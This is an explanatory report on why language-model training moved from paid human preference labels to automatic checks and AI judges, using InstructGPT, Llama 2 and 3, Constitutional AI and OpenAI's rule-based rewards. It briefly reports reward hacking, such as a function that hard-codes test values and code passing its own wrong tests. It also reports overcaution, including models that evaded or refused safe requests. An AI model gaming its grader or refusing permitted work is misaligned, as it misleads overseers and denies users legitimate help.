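# Labelling cost and the move from human preferences to verifiable rewards and AI feedback

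## How models are trained on feedback, and three explanations for the change

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is a poor assistant. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Post-training turns the model into something people can use. Much of this consists of having the model produce answers, judging them, and adjusting the model so that better answers become more likely.

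Until about 2023 those judgements came mainly from people whom developers paid to say which answer was better. By 2025 much of the feedback came from programs that check mathematics and code, and from other AI models acting as judges. Developers may have made the change to save money, since programs cost far less than people. They may also have made it because people are slow, or because an automatic check trains a better model on some tasks, in which case the saving was a side effect.

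### The training loop

The standard method dates from 2022, when OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The contractors wrote the examples, which covered about 13,000 prompts. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

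Then came preference comparisons. A contractor saw one prompt with between four and nine answers from the model and ranked them. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one sitting produced many judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one". OpenAI gathered rankings for 33,000 prompts and trained a reward model on them: a second language model, altered so that it outputs a single number, the score of an answer. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity small:

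loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the gap would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's nearly three times as strongly. Only the gap matters, much as in chess ratings, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing.

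The last step was reinforcement learning. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. OpenAI ran 256,000 of these attempts, called rollouts, on about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels at this stage. It also reduced the reward as the policy moved away from its starting point, because a policy optimised too strongly for the score produces answers that the reward model overrates. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

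Reward models exist because human feedback is expensive. Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that using human feedback directly as the reward was "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. In their experiments with Atari games and simulated robots, they instead trained a reward model on contractors' comparisons of pairs of clips. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds. Between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for a task, and the feedback covered less than 1% of what the system did.

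A reward model learns from answers the policy gave earlier, and it becomes less accurate as the policy's new answers become less like them, a problem called staleness. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training improved results and stopped the policy from exploiting flaws in the learned reward. Ouyang and colleagues say the comparison and reinforcement learning steps can be repeated continuously, but most of their comparisons came from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

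### Where AI feedback and automatic checks come in

The newer methods keep this loop but change the source of the judgement. With AI feedback (also RLAIF), a judge model replaces the contractor. It can compare pairs of answers, which then train a reward model as before, or it can score rollouts directly. With a verifiable reward (RLVR), a checking program replaces the reward model. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, gives a prompt of each kind.

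A request to explain opportunity cost, for example, has many acceptable answers, and choosing between them means weighing clarity, accuracy and completeness. A program can't check a response against a single correct answer, so the reward has to come from a person, a reward model trained on people's choices, or a judge model, which may grade against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

Another prompt might ask for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The policy can reason at any length but must put its final answer in an agreed format. A few lines of code extract that answer and compare it with the correct one, 77, giving a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

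A coding task can be checked in much the same way as the sum. If the prompt asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, the checker runs the function and tests that it gives 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10. Many different programs are correct, and the checker works without a list of them. But it is only as good as its tests, and a function that merely stored those three values would also pass. This is a small case of reward hacking, which means earning the reward through a flaw in the grader.

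Real training runs mix these sources. In the lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Lambert says that the clean distinction between RLHF and RLVR is useful for teaching but rare in practice.

### What each source costs

If people supply every reward in a training run, the cost is the price per judgement times the number of rewards, so doubling the run doubles the cost. At an illustrative price of $1 per judgement, having people score InstructGPT's 256,000 rollouts would have cost $256,000 for one model, and OpenAI trained models of three sizes.

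With a reward model, the number of human labels needed no longer depends on N. OpenAI used a single reward model for all three model sizes, so rankings on 33,000 prompts yielded at least 768,000 scores, and could have yielded millions more for little beyond the cost of computing. But labels can go stale as the policy improves. If the developer has to refresh them, the labelling cost is the price per label times the number of labels per round times the number of rounds.

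With a checker, nearly all the cost comes at the start. In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei describes this as front-loading, because checking any one solution is trivial once somebody has written the answer key or a good set of tests. Lambert notes that RLVR can go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. Each pass produces new answers that a person would have to read, but the same answer key can check them all.

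The fixed cost recurs, though, because someone has to find harder problems as the policy improves. The usual algorithms learn nothing from a problem if every attempt at it passes or every attempt fails, so developers favour problems that the policy solves roughly 20 to 80% of the time, according to Lambert. The training itself is not cheap either. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), generating rollouts took 5 to 14 times as much computing as learning from them. Developers pay for rollouts whatever supplies the reward, so labelling cost here excludes that expense and covers only money paid to people for judgements or example answers.

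A judge model still costs money to use, but Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts an AI judgement at under a cent and a human one at a dollar or more.

### The change in outline, 2022 to 2026

- **March 2022.** OpenAI published the InstructGPT recipe, and in November released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way.
- **December 2022.** Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers against written principles. The term RLAIF comes from this work.
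- **2023.** Meta put Llama 2 through repeated rounds of RLHF on human comparisons. UltraFeedback, the first prominent preference dataset made by AI, gave smaller groups a way round buying their own.
- **September 2024.** OpenAI released a preview of o1, which reasons at length before it answers. With DeepSeek's R1 it was the first model to make a success of large-scale training on verifiable rewards.
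- **November 2024.** Ai2's Tülu 3 gave RLVR its name.
- **January 2025.** DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, and other developers quickly adopted the approach.
- **2025.** Rubrics extended reinforcement learning to questions without a checkable answer. By December, with DeepSeek V3.2, the training had spread from single problems to tool use, in RL environments (software settings with tasks and graders in which a model practises).
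- **2026.** Several developers, DeepSeek among them, trained separate specialist models with reinforcement learning and then used these as teachers for one final model.

Models are still trained on human judgement. Lambert reports that AI-written examples have largely replaced human-written ones in supervised fine-tuning. For preference comparisons, he reports that academic tests find AI judgements about as good as human ones, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Any explanation of the change also has to account for this continued use of human data.

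### Three explanations

One way to distinguish the three explanations is to ask what developers would have done if human judgements had become free in 2023 but stayed as slow and inconsistent as before. If *labelling cost* was the reason for the change, developers would have kept using human judgements. If *scalability* was the reason, they would still have switched, because people could not provide enough judgements or provide them soon enough. If human judgements had also become instant and unlimited, developers would have switched only if they expected the automatic signal to produce a better model, which is the *capability gain* explanation.

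Scalability covers volume, speed and staleness. The InstructGPT run updated its policy after every 512 rollouts, about 500 times in all. Human data arrives more slowly. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data, worth around $500,000, in which a vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks and the buyer spends the first weeks calibrating. Buyers have to book mathematics and coding workers weeks ahead. Paying more helps only to a point, because the vendors themselves are short of suitable workers.

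The case for capability gain starts with the noise in human preferences. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a reward model predicted the choices of contractors whose labels it had not been trained on about 70% of the time. People also pass on their habits to the model. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their model hedged too much partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. Checking whether a sum comes to 77 avoids both problems.

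The new methods needed strong models to begin with. Lambert dates reliable AI judging to models of the GPT-4 class, and reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have become workable only with base models from about 2024. This explains the timing of the change under any of the three accounts, including the one based on cost, since a cheap AI judge saves no money if it judges badly. The timing is therefore not evidence for capability gain.

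The explanations do part ways on other evidence:

| If the cause was | Developers' stated reasons should stress | The first domains to move should be | Well-funded developers should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling cost | Price per label and tight budgets | Those where people cost most compared with an adequate substitute | Move later than poorer ones, and spend less on people afterwards |
| Scalability | Throughput, delay, outdated labels | Those that need the most rollouts, or where the policy changes fastest | Move once runs grow large, whatever their budget |
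| Capability gain | Better results, limits of human judgement | Those with objective checks | Move early, and go on paying people wherever human data still helps |

The order in which domains moved away from human preferences is limited evidence for any one explanation. An early move in mathematics and code fits all three, because these domains have objective checks but also need expensive experts and very many rollouts. An early move to AI judges in chat and safety would be stronger evidence, pointing towards cost or scale, because those domains have no answer key.

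Wei's essay combines the capability and scalability explanations. His "verifier's law" holds that a task is easier to train AI on the more it has five properties: an objective truth, fast checking, checking of many solutions at once, low noise, and a reward that ranks solutions by quality. Fast and parallel checking concern scalability, and the other three concern the quality of the signal. The list does not include price. As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most popular benchmarks and that these are easy to verify. But he also observes that benchmarks which are hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so the popular ones would tend to be easy to verify even if his law were false.

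Rich developers probably provide the best test of whether labelling cost drove the change, because they could have kept paying for human labels. But a rich company's research team can still be short of money. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their data and computing together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had, yet most of their comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor "for cost reasons".

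### Why stated reasons are imperfect evidence

Developers often give reasons in their papers, but these are hard to count, partly because "expensive" can mean more than one thing. Christiano and colleagues called direct human feedback prohibitively expensive because it required thousands of hours of somebody's attention, which is a problem of both money and time. A later author who writes that human labels are "costly and do not scale" has endorsed two explanations.

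The published record also overrepresents groups for whom price was a problem. Groups working in the open publish their methods in the most detail, and Lambert recalls that after ChatGPT most of them could not afford the $100,000 to $1 million that a serious preference dataset cost. Their papers are therefore likely to mention price. The companies with the largest budgets disclose the least about their data, and they have a commercial motive for secrecy if human comparisons give them an edge. Nobody outside these companies knows what mix of human and AI preference data went into the latest leading models.

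Finally, a paper makes the case for a method after it has worked, so the motive it gives may not be the original one. A team may have tried AI labels to save money, found that the model improved, and written up the improvement, or tried them to improve the model and written up the savings. Spending and the choice of domains are harder to misrepresent afterwards, so they deserve more weight where they conflict with a paper's stated motive.

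## Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3: buying human preferences at scale

Meta is the main exception to this secrecy. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download and most companies could use commercially. It also published how many human comparisons it had collected for the chat version, week by week. It did not publish what the comparisons cost, which outsiders have since tried to estimate.

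Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for Llama 2 and Llama 3, told the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that after ChatGPT came out, Meta's leadership wanted a competitor as soon as possible. He said he had an annotation budget "in millions of dollars" but almost no guidance on how to spend it, because nobody had published whether such a model needed 100,000 human labels or 10 million.

### From written answers to comparisons

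Scialom first planned to buy another 100,000 written answers for supervised fine-tuning, plus a few comparisons because everyone else was using them. He changed his mind a few weeks into the project, when a human evaluation showed that the model's answers were usually better than the annotators' own. He wondered whether the annotators were bad, but after looking at the answers he concluded that the model was good.

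Meta began fine-tuning Llama 2 on public instruction datasets, then found that a few thousand carefully written examples from its own vendors worked better than millions of outside ones (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Quality still varied a lot between vendors. When Meta checked 180 examples by hand, the model's answers were often competitive with the human ones. Meta stopped at 27,540 written examples and moved its annotators to comparing model answers.

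Meta redirected most of its labelling effort after checking only 180 examples, which is weak evidence for such a large decision. From then on, the model wrote the answers and people only chose between them, an early case of machine output replacing paid human work.

Touvron and colleagues write that reinforcement learning had proved highly effective, "particularly given its cost and time effectiveness". They were comparing it with having people write answers, and their reinforcement learning still depended on people comparing answers. They give no figures for the saving.

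Most of the passage is about quality. Annotators' answers vary in quality, and a model trained to imitate them learns from the bad ones as well as the good. It also can't get much better than the most skilled annotators. But people can recognise an answer that is better than they could write themselves. Scialom, for example, said he is terrible at writing haiku but can tell which of two he prefers.

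Meta would probably have stopped using human-written answers even if they had been free, because the model could already write better ones. The main benefit of this first substitution was therefore a more capable model, though it also saved some money.

### What the annotators did

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers, chose one, and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure). The two answers came from different versions of the model, with different settings for randomness. Meta used pairs instead of the longer rankings that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, mainly to collect a wider variety of prompts.

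The grades entered the reward model's training through a small change to the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin m is larger when the annotator had a stronger preference. In one version it was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 and 1/3 for the next two grades, and 0 for the weakest. For the earlier pair of answers, with scores of 1.5 and 0.5, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart. The margin raised accuracy on Meta's helpfulness data only from 62.5% to 63.0%, and Meta dropped it for Llama 3.

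Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims can conflict. Refusing a dangerous request, for example, is safe but unhelpful. Annotators worked on each aim separately, with different instructions. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score as the reward if the prompt was tagged as safety-related or the safety score was below 0.15, and used the helpfulness score otherwise.

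Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Anthropic's public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, among the best known at the time, had about 166,000 between them. Even with a budget of millions, Meta collected slowly at first. Its first batch held 5,561 comparisons and its last 249,356. The first seven weeks produced only a fifth of the total and the last three produced 45%. Touvron and colleagues attribute the increase to adding annotators and to the annotators working faster with practice.

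Even at their fastest, human annotators could not have scored Llama 2's answers as quickly as training produced them. In the last stage of training, each update used 512 new answers and took about 330 seconds for the largest model. In their busiest week, the annotators averaged about 136 comparisons in that time, counting nights and weekends. Having them score the answers directly would have stretched a run of 18 to 37 hours to between about three and six days, which would have been slow and expensive but still possible. Annotator speed became a much more serious limit when developers moved to longer reinforcement learning runs.

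### Would GPT-4 have done as well?

Meta tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as a substitute by asking it which answer was better in 1,000 comparisons held back from each batch. On the helpfulness comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with Meta's annotators 58.6% of the time, against 63.2% for Meta's helpfulness reward model. On safety, the rates were 58.1% for GPT-4 and 64.5% for Meta's safety reward model, and guessing would give 50% on either set.

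The comparison favoured Meta's models because they had learned from the same pool of annotators, working to the same instructions, while GPT-4 was simply asked to choose the better answer. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the models predict Meta's annotators than of how well they judge answers in general. GPT-4 still beat the other outside reward models on these two tests, without any training for the task.

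Still, Meta wanted its reward model to predict its annotators' preferences, and in 2023 human data did this better. OpenAI's terms of service also restricted the use of its models' output to train competitors. This worried researchers, but the worry had faded by the time of *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025), a post in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. Meta's decision to pay people therefore can't show how it would have weighed human labels against an AI judge that it was free to use.

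To choose between candidate versions of Llama 2, Meta relied first on its reward models' scores, "to save costs and increase iteration speed", and kept human evaluation for the major versions.

### Staleness in practice

Llama 2's chat model went through five successive versions of RLHF. The first four used only rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the model is trained on the highest-scoring one. In the fifth, Meta added reinforcement learning of the kind OpenAI had used.

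Meta collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers before each training round so that its reward models would stay accurate as the model changed. The training schedule therefore depended on the annotators' weekly deliveries.

Old comparisons still had value, and Meta kept them in the reward models' training data. Even public datasets about other companies' models did no visible harm. But new comparisons became harder to make as the model improved, because annotators more often faced two good answers. The share they graded "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply. The helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs with a clear winner but on only 54.7% of the near-ties, which is not much better than chance.

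The average example also grew longer, from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last. Late in the project, each comparison therefore took more work and improved the reward model less. As a developer's model improves, progress slows and the developer gets less for each dollar it spends on comparisons.

### The bill

Published estimates suggest that human labelling costs $1 to $10 per comparison. At those prices, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would have cost between $1.4 million and $14.2 million.

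Lambert's estimate fell inside that range only after he revised it. His first figure was around $20 million, which Latent Space's *Llama 2* episode repeated in the week of the release. A few days later, in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, he cut it to about $8 million because he had overlooked that each opening prompt led to a conversation of about four turns. That works out at roughly $5.60 per comparison. He estimated that the whole project cost $20 million to $45 million.

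Pretraining the four sizes of Llama 2 took 3,311,616 hours on Nvidia A100 processors. Dataku's blog post *The real cost of training Llama 2* lists August 2023 rental prices of $1.10 to $3.54 an hour, which gives a total of $3.6 million to $11.7 million. Meta owned its machines and did not pay those prices, and the total leaves out experiments. But if Lambert is roughly right, the human comparisons cost about as much as renting the processors for pretraining would have, a far higher ratio than for InstructGPT.

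By 2023 labelling was a noticeable expense even for a company as rich as Meta, but its results gave it reasons to buy more. The reward models were still becoming more accurate as Meta collected more comparisons, and Touvron and colleagues took this as a sign that further annotation would help. Scialom was asked a year later how much preference data was enough, and said only that the gains were "not plateauing yet".

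### What stayed human in Llama 3

Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, and a larger set, including one with 405 billion parameters, that July. People still wrote prompts and compared pairs of answers, now over six rounds of training. In a new step described in Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators could improve the answer they had chosen, either by editing it directly or by telling the model what to fix. Scialom explained that a comparison teaches the model little when both answers are bad, as often happens with code, while a corrected answer gives it something better to learn from.

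Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected to date and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers for supervised fine-tuning. It then trained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from the comparisons instead of having a reward model score new answers. Meta mainly used the latest batches for DPO so that the data matched the current model. It also discarded comparisons in the two weakest grades, so it paid for many judgements that it never used in training.

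Scialom said that by Llama 3, post-training contained almost no answers written by people, because annotators would have written worse ones than Llama 2. Meta had Llama 2 write the starting set instead. Besides giving preferences, people edited answers, supplied mathematics questions in areas where the model was weak, and wrote examples in other languages, although human annotations made up just 2.4% of the supervised data for those languages. Interconnects (2024) therefore slightly overstated the change when it called preference data the only human part left in a post on Llama 3.1.

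The mix of domains shows where the people were working:

| Domain | Share of human comparisons | Share of supervised fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Code | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Other languages | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Exam-like questions | none listed | 8.1% |
| Long documents | none listed | 0.1% |

Code, reasoning and tools accounted for 13% of Llama 3's human comparisons but 36% of its supervised examples, most of them written by models. According to Scialom, Meta had bought no annotation for code or reasoning for Llama 2. It therefore had no large human workforce to replace in these domains when it began serious work on them for Llama 3, and it used mostly synthetic data from the start.

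### Why code and long documents went to machines

Meta's report says it used synthetic code because, although intensive human annotation could in theory have fixed the model's coding problems, synthetic data did so "at a lower cost and higher scale, unconstrained by the expertise level of annotators". The report doesn't rank cost, scalability and capability. Scialom didn't rank his reasons either when he explained why RLHF beat paying people to write code: it was more scalable, cost less, was easier and generally gave better results.

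Meta generated over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples and tested about a million of them by running the code. For each of these, Llama 3 wrote a programming problem based on a random snippet of real code, then a solution and tests for it. Software checked the solution's syntax and ran the tests. If the solution failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. Of these examples, only those that passed every check went into training. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected.

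Meta added the tests because training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own unchecked code did not help and sometimes made it worse, although smaller Llama models improved when they trained on a larger model's code. Running the code supplied information that the model did not already have. This is good evidence that Meta added the tests to make the model more capable, since unchecked examples would have been even cheaper. It is weaker evidence that checked examples work better than expert-written ones, because Meta reports no trial comparing similar numbers of each.

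The checks were also imperfect, because the model wrote its own tests and could change them when a solution failed, so wrong code could pass a matching wrong test. Meta used the results to filter examples for supervised fine-tuning. It did not yet use them as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is what RLVR does.

Meta took a similar approach to mathematics. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a shortage of hard questions and of correct step-by-step solutions. Meta had Llama 3 write several solutions to each question and kept those that reached the right answer. It also trained reward models to catch solutions that reached the right answer through faulty steps.

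Meta found it largely impractical to have people annotate long documents because reading them was so tedious and slow. The average example held about 37,000 tokens of context, or roughly two hours of reading. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 write questions and summaries instead. Annotators' time also costs money, so this case supports scalability as a reason for the switch but doesn't rule out cost.

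For tool use, by contrast, Meta relied on people to teach Llama 3 to call a search engine or run Python, even though automatic checks seem well suited to the task, since software can at least check whether a call works. Annotators judged individual messages within a conversation instead of whole answers. Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples so that they would have fewer mistakes to correct. Rejection sampling, which had worked elsewhere, brought no gains on Meta's tool benchmarks.

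### Did Meta spend less on people?

The available figures suggest that Meta's spending on human data rose, whereas it should have fallen if labelling cost had driven these changes. Lambert thought Meta had probably spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data for Llama 3.1, compared with his figure of $8 million for Llama 2. He later estimated the total cost of post-training, including staff, at $10 million to $20 million for Llama 2 and over $50 million for Llama 3.1.

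These are Lambert's estimates as an outsider, and he based the 2024 figure partly on rumour. Meta's own numbers don't show whether he was right. The model card for the first Llama 3 models mentions over 10 million human-annotated examples. If each were a comparison at Llama 2's estimated price, they would have cost about $56 million, far above Lambert's range. Meta was probably counting something smaller, such as single answers or turns in a conversation, since Lambert believed that the amount of preference data was similar to Llama 2's. On that reading, Meta bought about as many human judgements in 2024 as in 2023, while models and automatic checks did most of the new work in code and mathematics.

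## Anthropic and OpenAI: written rules in place of human safety labels

Meta paid annotators to judge safety as well as helpfulness. In December 2022, seven months before Meta released Llama 2, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. People wrote a short list of principles, which Anthropic called a constitution, and a language model applied them.

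Anthropic's previous assistant, which had learned both helpfulness and harmlessness from human comparisons, was evasive. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep refusing for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the labels, because Anthropic had simply asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless answer, and a refusal such as "I can't answer that" counts as harmless.

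### How Constitutional AI works

Anthropic started with a model trained only to be helpful, which usually complied with dangerous requests. Researchers gave it a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, then told it to criticise its answer according to a principle and rewrite it. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model then criticises this answer because it invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and its new answer advises against it.

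The model did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model wrote the rest. Anthropic then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones to keep it useful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful. With large models, skipping the critique made hardly any difference.

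The second stage was RLHF with a judge model replacing the crowdworkers who had labelled harm. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The judge was given both answers as multiple-choice options, along with a principle for choosing between them, such as picking the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

Anthropic used the judge's probabilities as labels, not just its choices. If the judge gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, the label p would be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The reward model's loss then becomes:

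loss = −p log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

With p = 1, this is the InstructGPT loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. With p = 0.75, it is lowest at a gap of about 1.1, so training stops pushing the scores apart there. These soft labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were always close to 0 or 1, and Anthropic had to limit them to between 0.4 and 0.6 to keep the policy from learning extreme responses.

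Anthropic trained the reward model on these 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

### Were the AI labels better?

Anthropic tested the models by having crowdworkers chat with two at a time and choose the better answer to each message. It collected about 18,400 choices across 24 versions of its models and converted them into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on AI harmlessness labels were less harmful than those trained on human ones, and they were almost never evasive. With too much training, they became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

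The comparison with AI labels was unfair to the human labels, because Anthropic had collected them under its old instructions. It told the crowdworkers who tested the finished models to prefer an answer that engaged with the question over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Models trained on the older labels had therefore learned to be evasive, which the test penalised. Collecting new human labels under the new instructions might have fixed much of the problem.

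Anthropic also tested the AI judges on 438 comparisons written by its researchers. The largest models did best when they reasoned before answering, and their accuracy approached that of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. So in 2022 AI labels were probably no more accurate than human ones. Their advantage was that Anthropic could change the instructions and get a new set of labels without using crowdworkers again. Google's direct comparison of AI and human labels in 2023 is better evidence on accuracy.

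### Anthropic's reasons

| Reason | What Anthropic meant | Does it concern money? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling supervision | AI can help people oversee models, including ones that outperform people | Partly, since AI supervision "may be more efficient" |
| Fewer labels | A short list of principles replaces tens of thousands of judgements | Indirectly |
| Less evasive answers | The assistant should explain why it objects | No |
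| Transparency | People can read a list of principles but can't make sense of a huge set of labels | No |
| Faster changes of objective | A new aim doesn't require new human labels | Mostly time, but also the cost of relabelling |

Bai and colleagues give no prices when they explain these motives. Outsiders estimate that human labelling costs $1 to $10 per comparison, so 182,831 new comparisons would have cost between $183,000 and $1.8 million. But Anthropic already had human harmlessness labels from its previous assistant, so replacing them saved little or nothing on this model. Any saving would come later, when the model or its objective changed.

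Bai and colleagues had found it valuable to keep updating the reward model with comparisons of the policy's latest answers, and with AI feedback they could automate this completely in later rounds. Automating the updates is a way to keep the comparisons from going stale, which supports the scalability explanation more than the one based on price. The researchers also hoped to spare people the "unsavory work" of trying to trick models into harmful answers, a motive unrelated to cost or performance.

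### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI wanted much more detailed rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, objected that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. A company that runs a chatbot needs to specify which requests to refuse and in what tone. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023.

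The rules divide requests into three kinds. The model should refuse a request for advice on committing a crime, briefly and without a lecture. It should decline to give methods of self-harm but respond with sympathy. It should comply with safe requests, including ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

A judge model then assesses each answer against simple statements, which Mu and colleagues call propositions. Examples are that the answer contains a short apology, that it is judgemental, or that it contains disallowed content. Judges are more accurate on these narrow questions than when they have to rate an answer against the whole rulebook at once. The judge's probability that each proposition is true enters a weighted sum, which OpenAI adds to the ordinary reward:

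total reward = r(answer) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Here r is the score from a reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness, each φ is a probability from the judge, and each w is a weight. The sum has 18 to 23 terms, depending on the kind of request, and some terms combine several propositions.

Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions a score of 2.0 and a polite refusal 1.0. Let the weights be 2 for refusing and −3 for disallowed content, leaving out the other terms. If the judge assigns a 95% probability that the polite reply is a refusal, that reply's total is 1.0 + 2 × 0.95 = 2.9. If it assigns a 90% probability that the instructions are disallowed, their total is 2.0 − 3 × 0.9 = −0.7, so the refusal now scores higher.

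OpenAI sets the weights with an algorithm rather than by hand. A model first writes a good answer and several deliberately flawed ones to each prompt, so their correct order is known from the start. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that, wherever possible, better answers score at least 1 point higher than worse ones. The adjustment takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

### How the rules compared with human labels

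For the human baseline, annotators who had worked with OpenAI's safety rules for months rated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, or nearly 27,000 answers in all. The rule-based method used the same prompts but needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which the researchers used to tune the judge's instructions. Both models also learned from human comparisons of helpfulness. Researchers on the team then graded the finished models' answers without knowing which model had written them:

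| Safety training | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is a kind of average that is high only when both percentages are high. It counts needless refusals and harmful answers equally, which is why the model with no safety training beats the one trained on human labels. A developer worried mainly about harm would choose the human-labelled model. The rules gave a better balance, but they did not make the model safer than human labels did.

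The human labels made the model overcautious because the instructions were incomplete. OpenAI had asked annotators for a varied set of answers, but hadn't said how often the set for a safe prompt should include an unnecessary refusal. Only a third of those sets included one, so the reward model was trained on far more good refusals than bad ones. The first model trained this way refused every safe request in the test. OpenAI discovered the problem only after reinforcement learning had finished, and repaired the data by adding bad refusals by hand. The table shows the repaired version.

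With rule-based rewards, the judge penalises each needless refusal the policy produces during training. Capability gain can still be a reason for the switch even though safety has no answer key, because a precise rule can partly replace one. Here, using such rules produced a better-balanced model than using thousands of ratings from experienced people.

The method also needed a strong model as the judge. A judge about the size of GPT-4 assessed 93.6% of the propositions correctly on average, compared with 74.8% for one trained with roughly 0.5% as much compute.

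### The price of a label and the cost of changing the rules

Mu and colleagues describe human safety data as often costly and slow to collect and maintain, and add that it can go out of date when safety guidelines change. This differs from the staleness caused by changes in the policy's answers, because the correct labels may change even when the answers stay the same.

In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. A developer that notices this can quickly correct its instructions, but existing labels will still reflect the old version. Fixing the labels often means relabelling or collecting new data, which the researchers call "expensive and time consuming".

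The size of OpenAI's human baseline gives a rough idea of the cost. Assume that each rating costs $1, that the rules change four times a year, and that each change makes a quarter of the ratings wrong. The bill for the first year is then:

price × ratings × (1 + share outdated per change × changes) = $1 × 26,800 × (1 + 0.25 × 4) = $53,600

Half of this is for the original ratings and half for relabelling. A cheaper vendor would reduce both halves, but relabelling would still double the bill. With rule-based rewards, the developer would start with 518 labels. Even if researchers did the labelling at $10 per label and had to replace a quarter of the labels at every change, the year's total would be about $10,400, plus the computing cost of the judge.

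The difference of roughly $43,000 would hardly matter to OpenAI. Its full bill would have been larger, since the experiment covered only four areas of harmful content, though safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's data. Delay was probably the bigger problem. If each round of relabelling took three weeks, OpenAI would spend 12 weeks of the year with labels that contradicted its rules. The work also involved weekly audits of the annotators and repeated clarification of their instructions, whereas a change to the judge's instructions applies to every answer at once.

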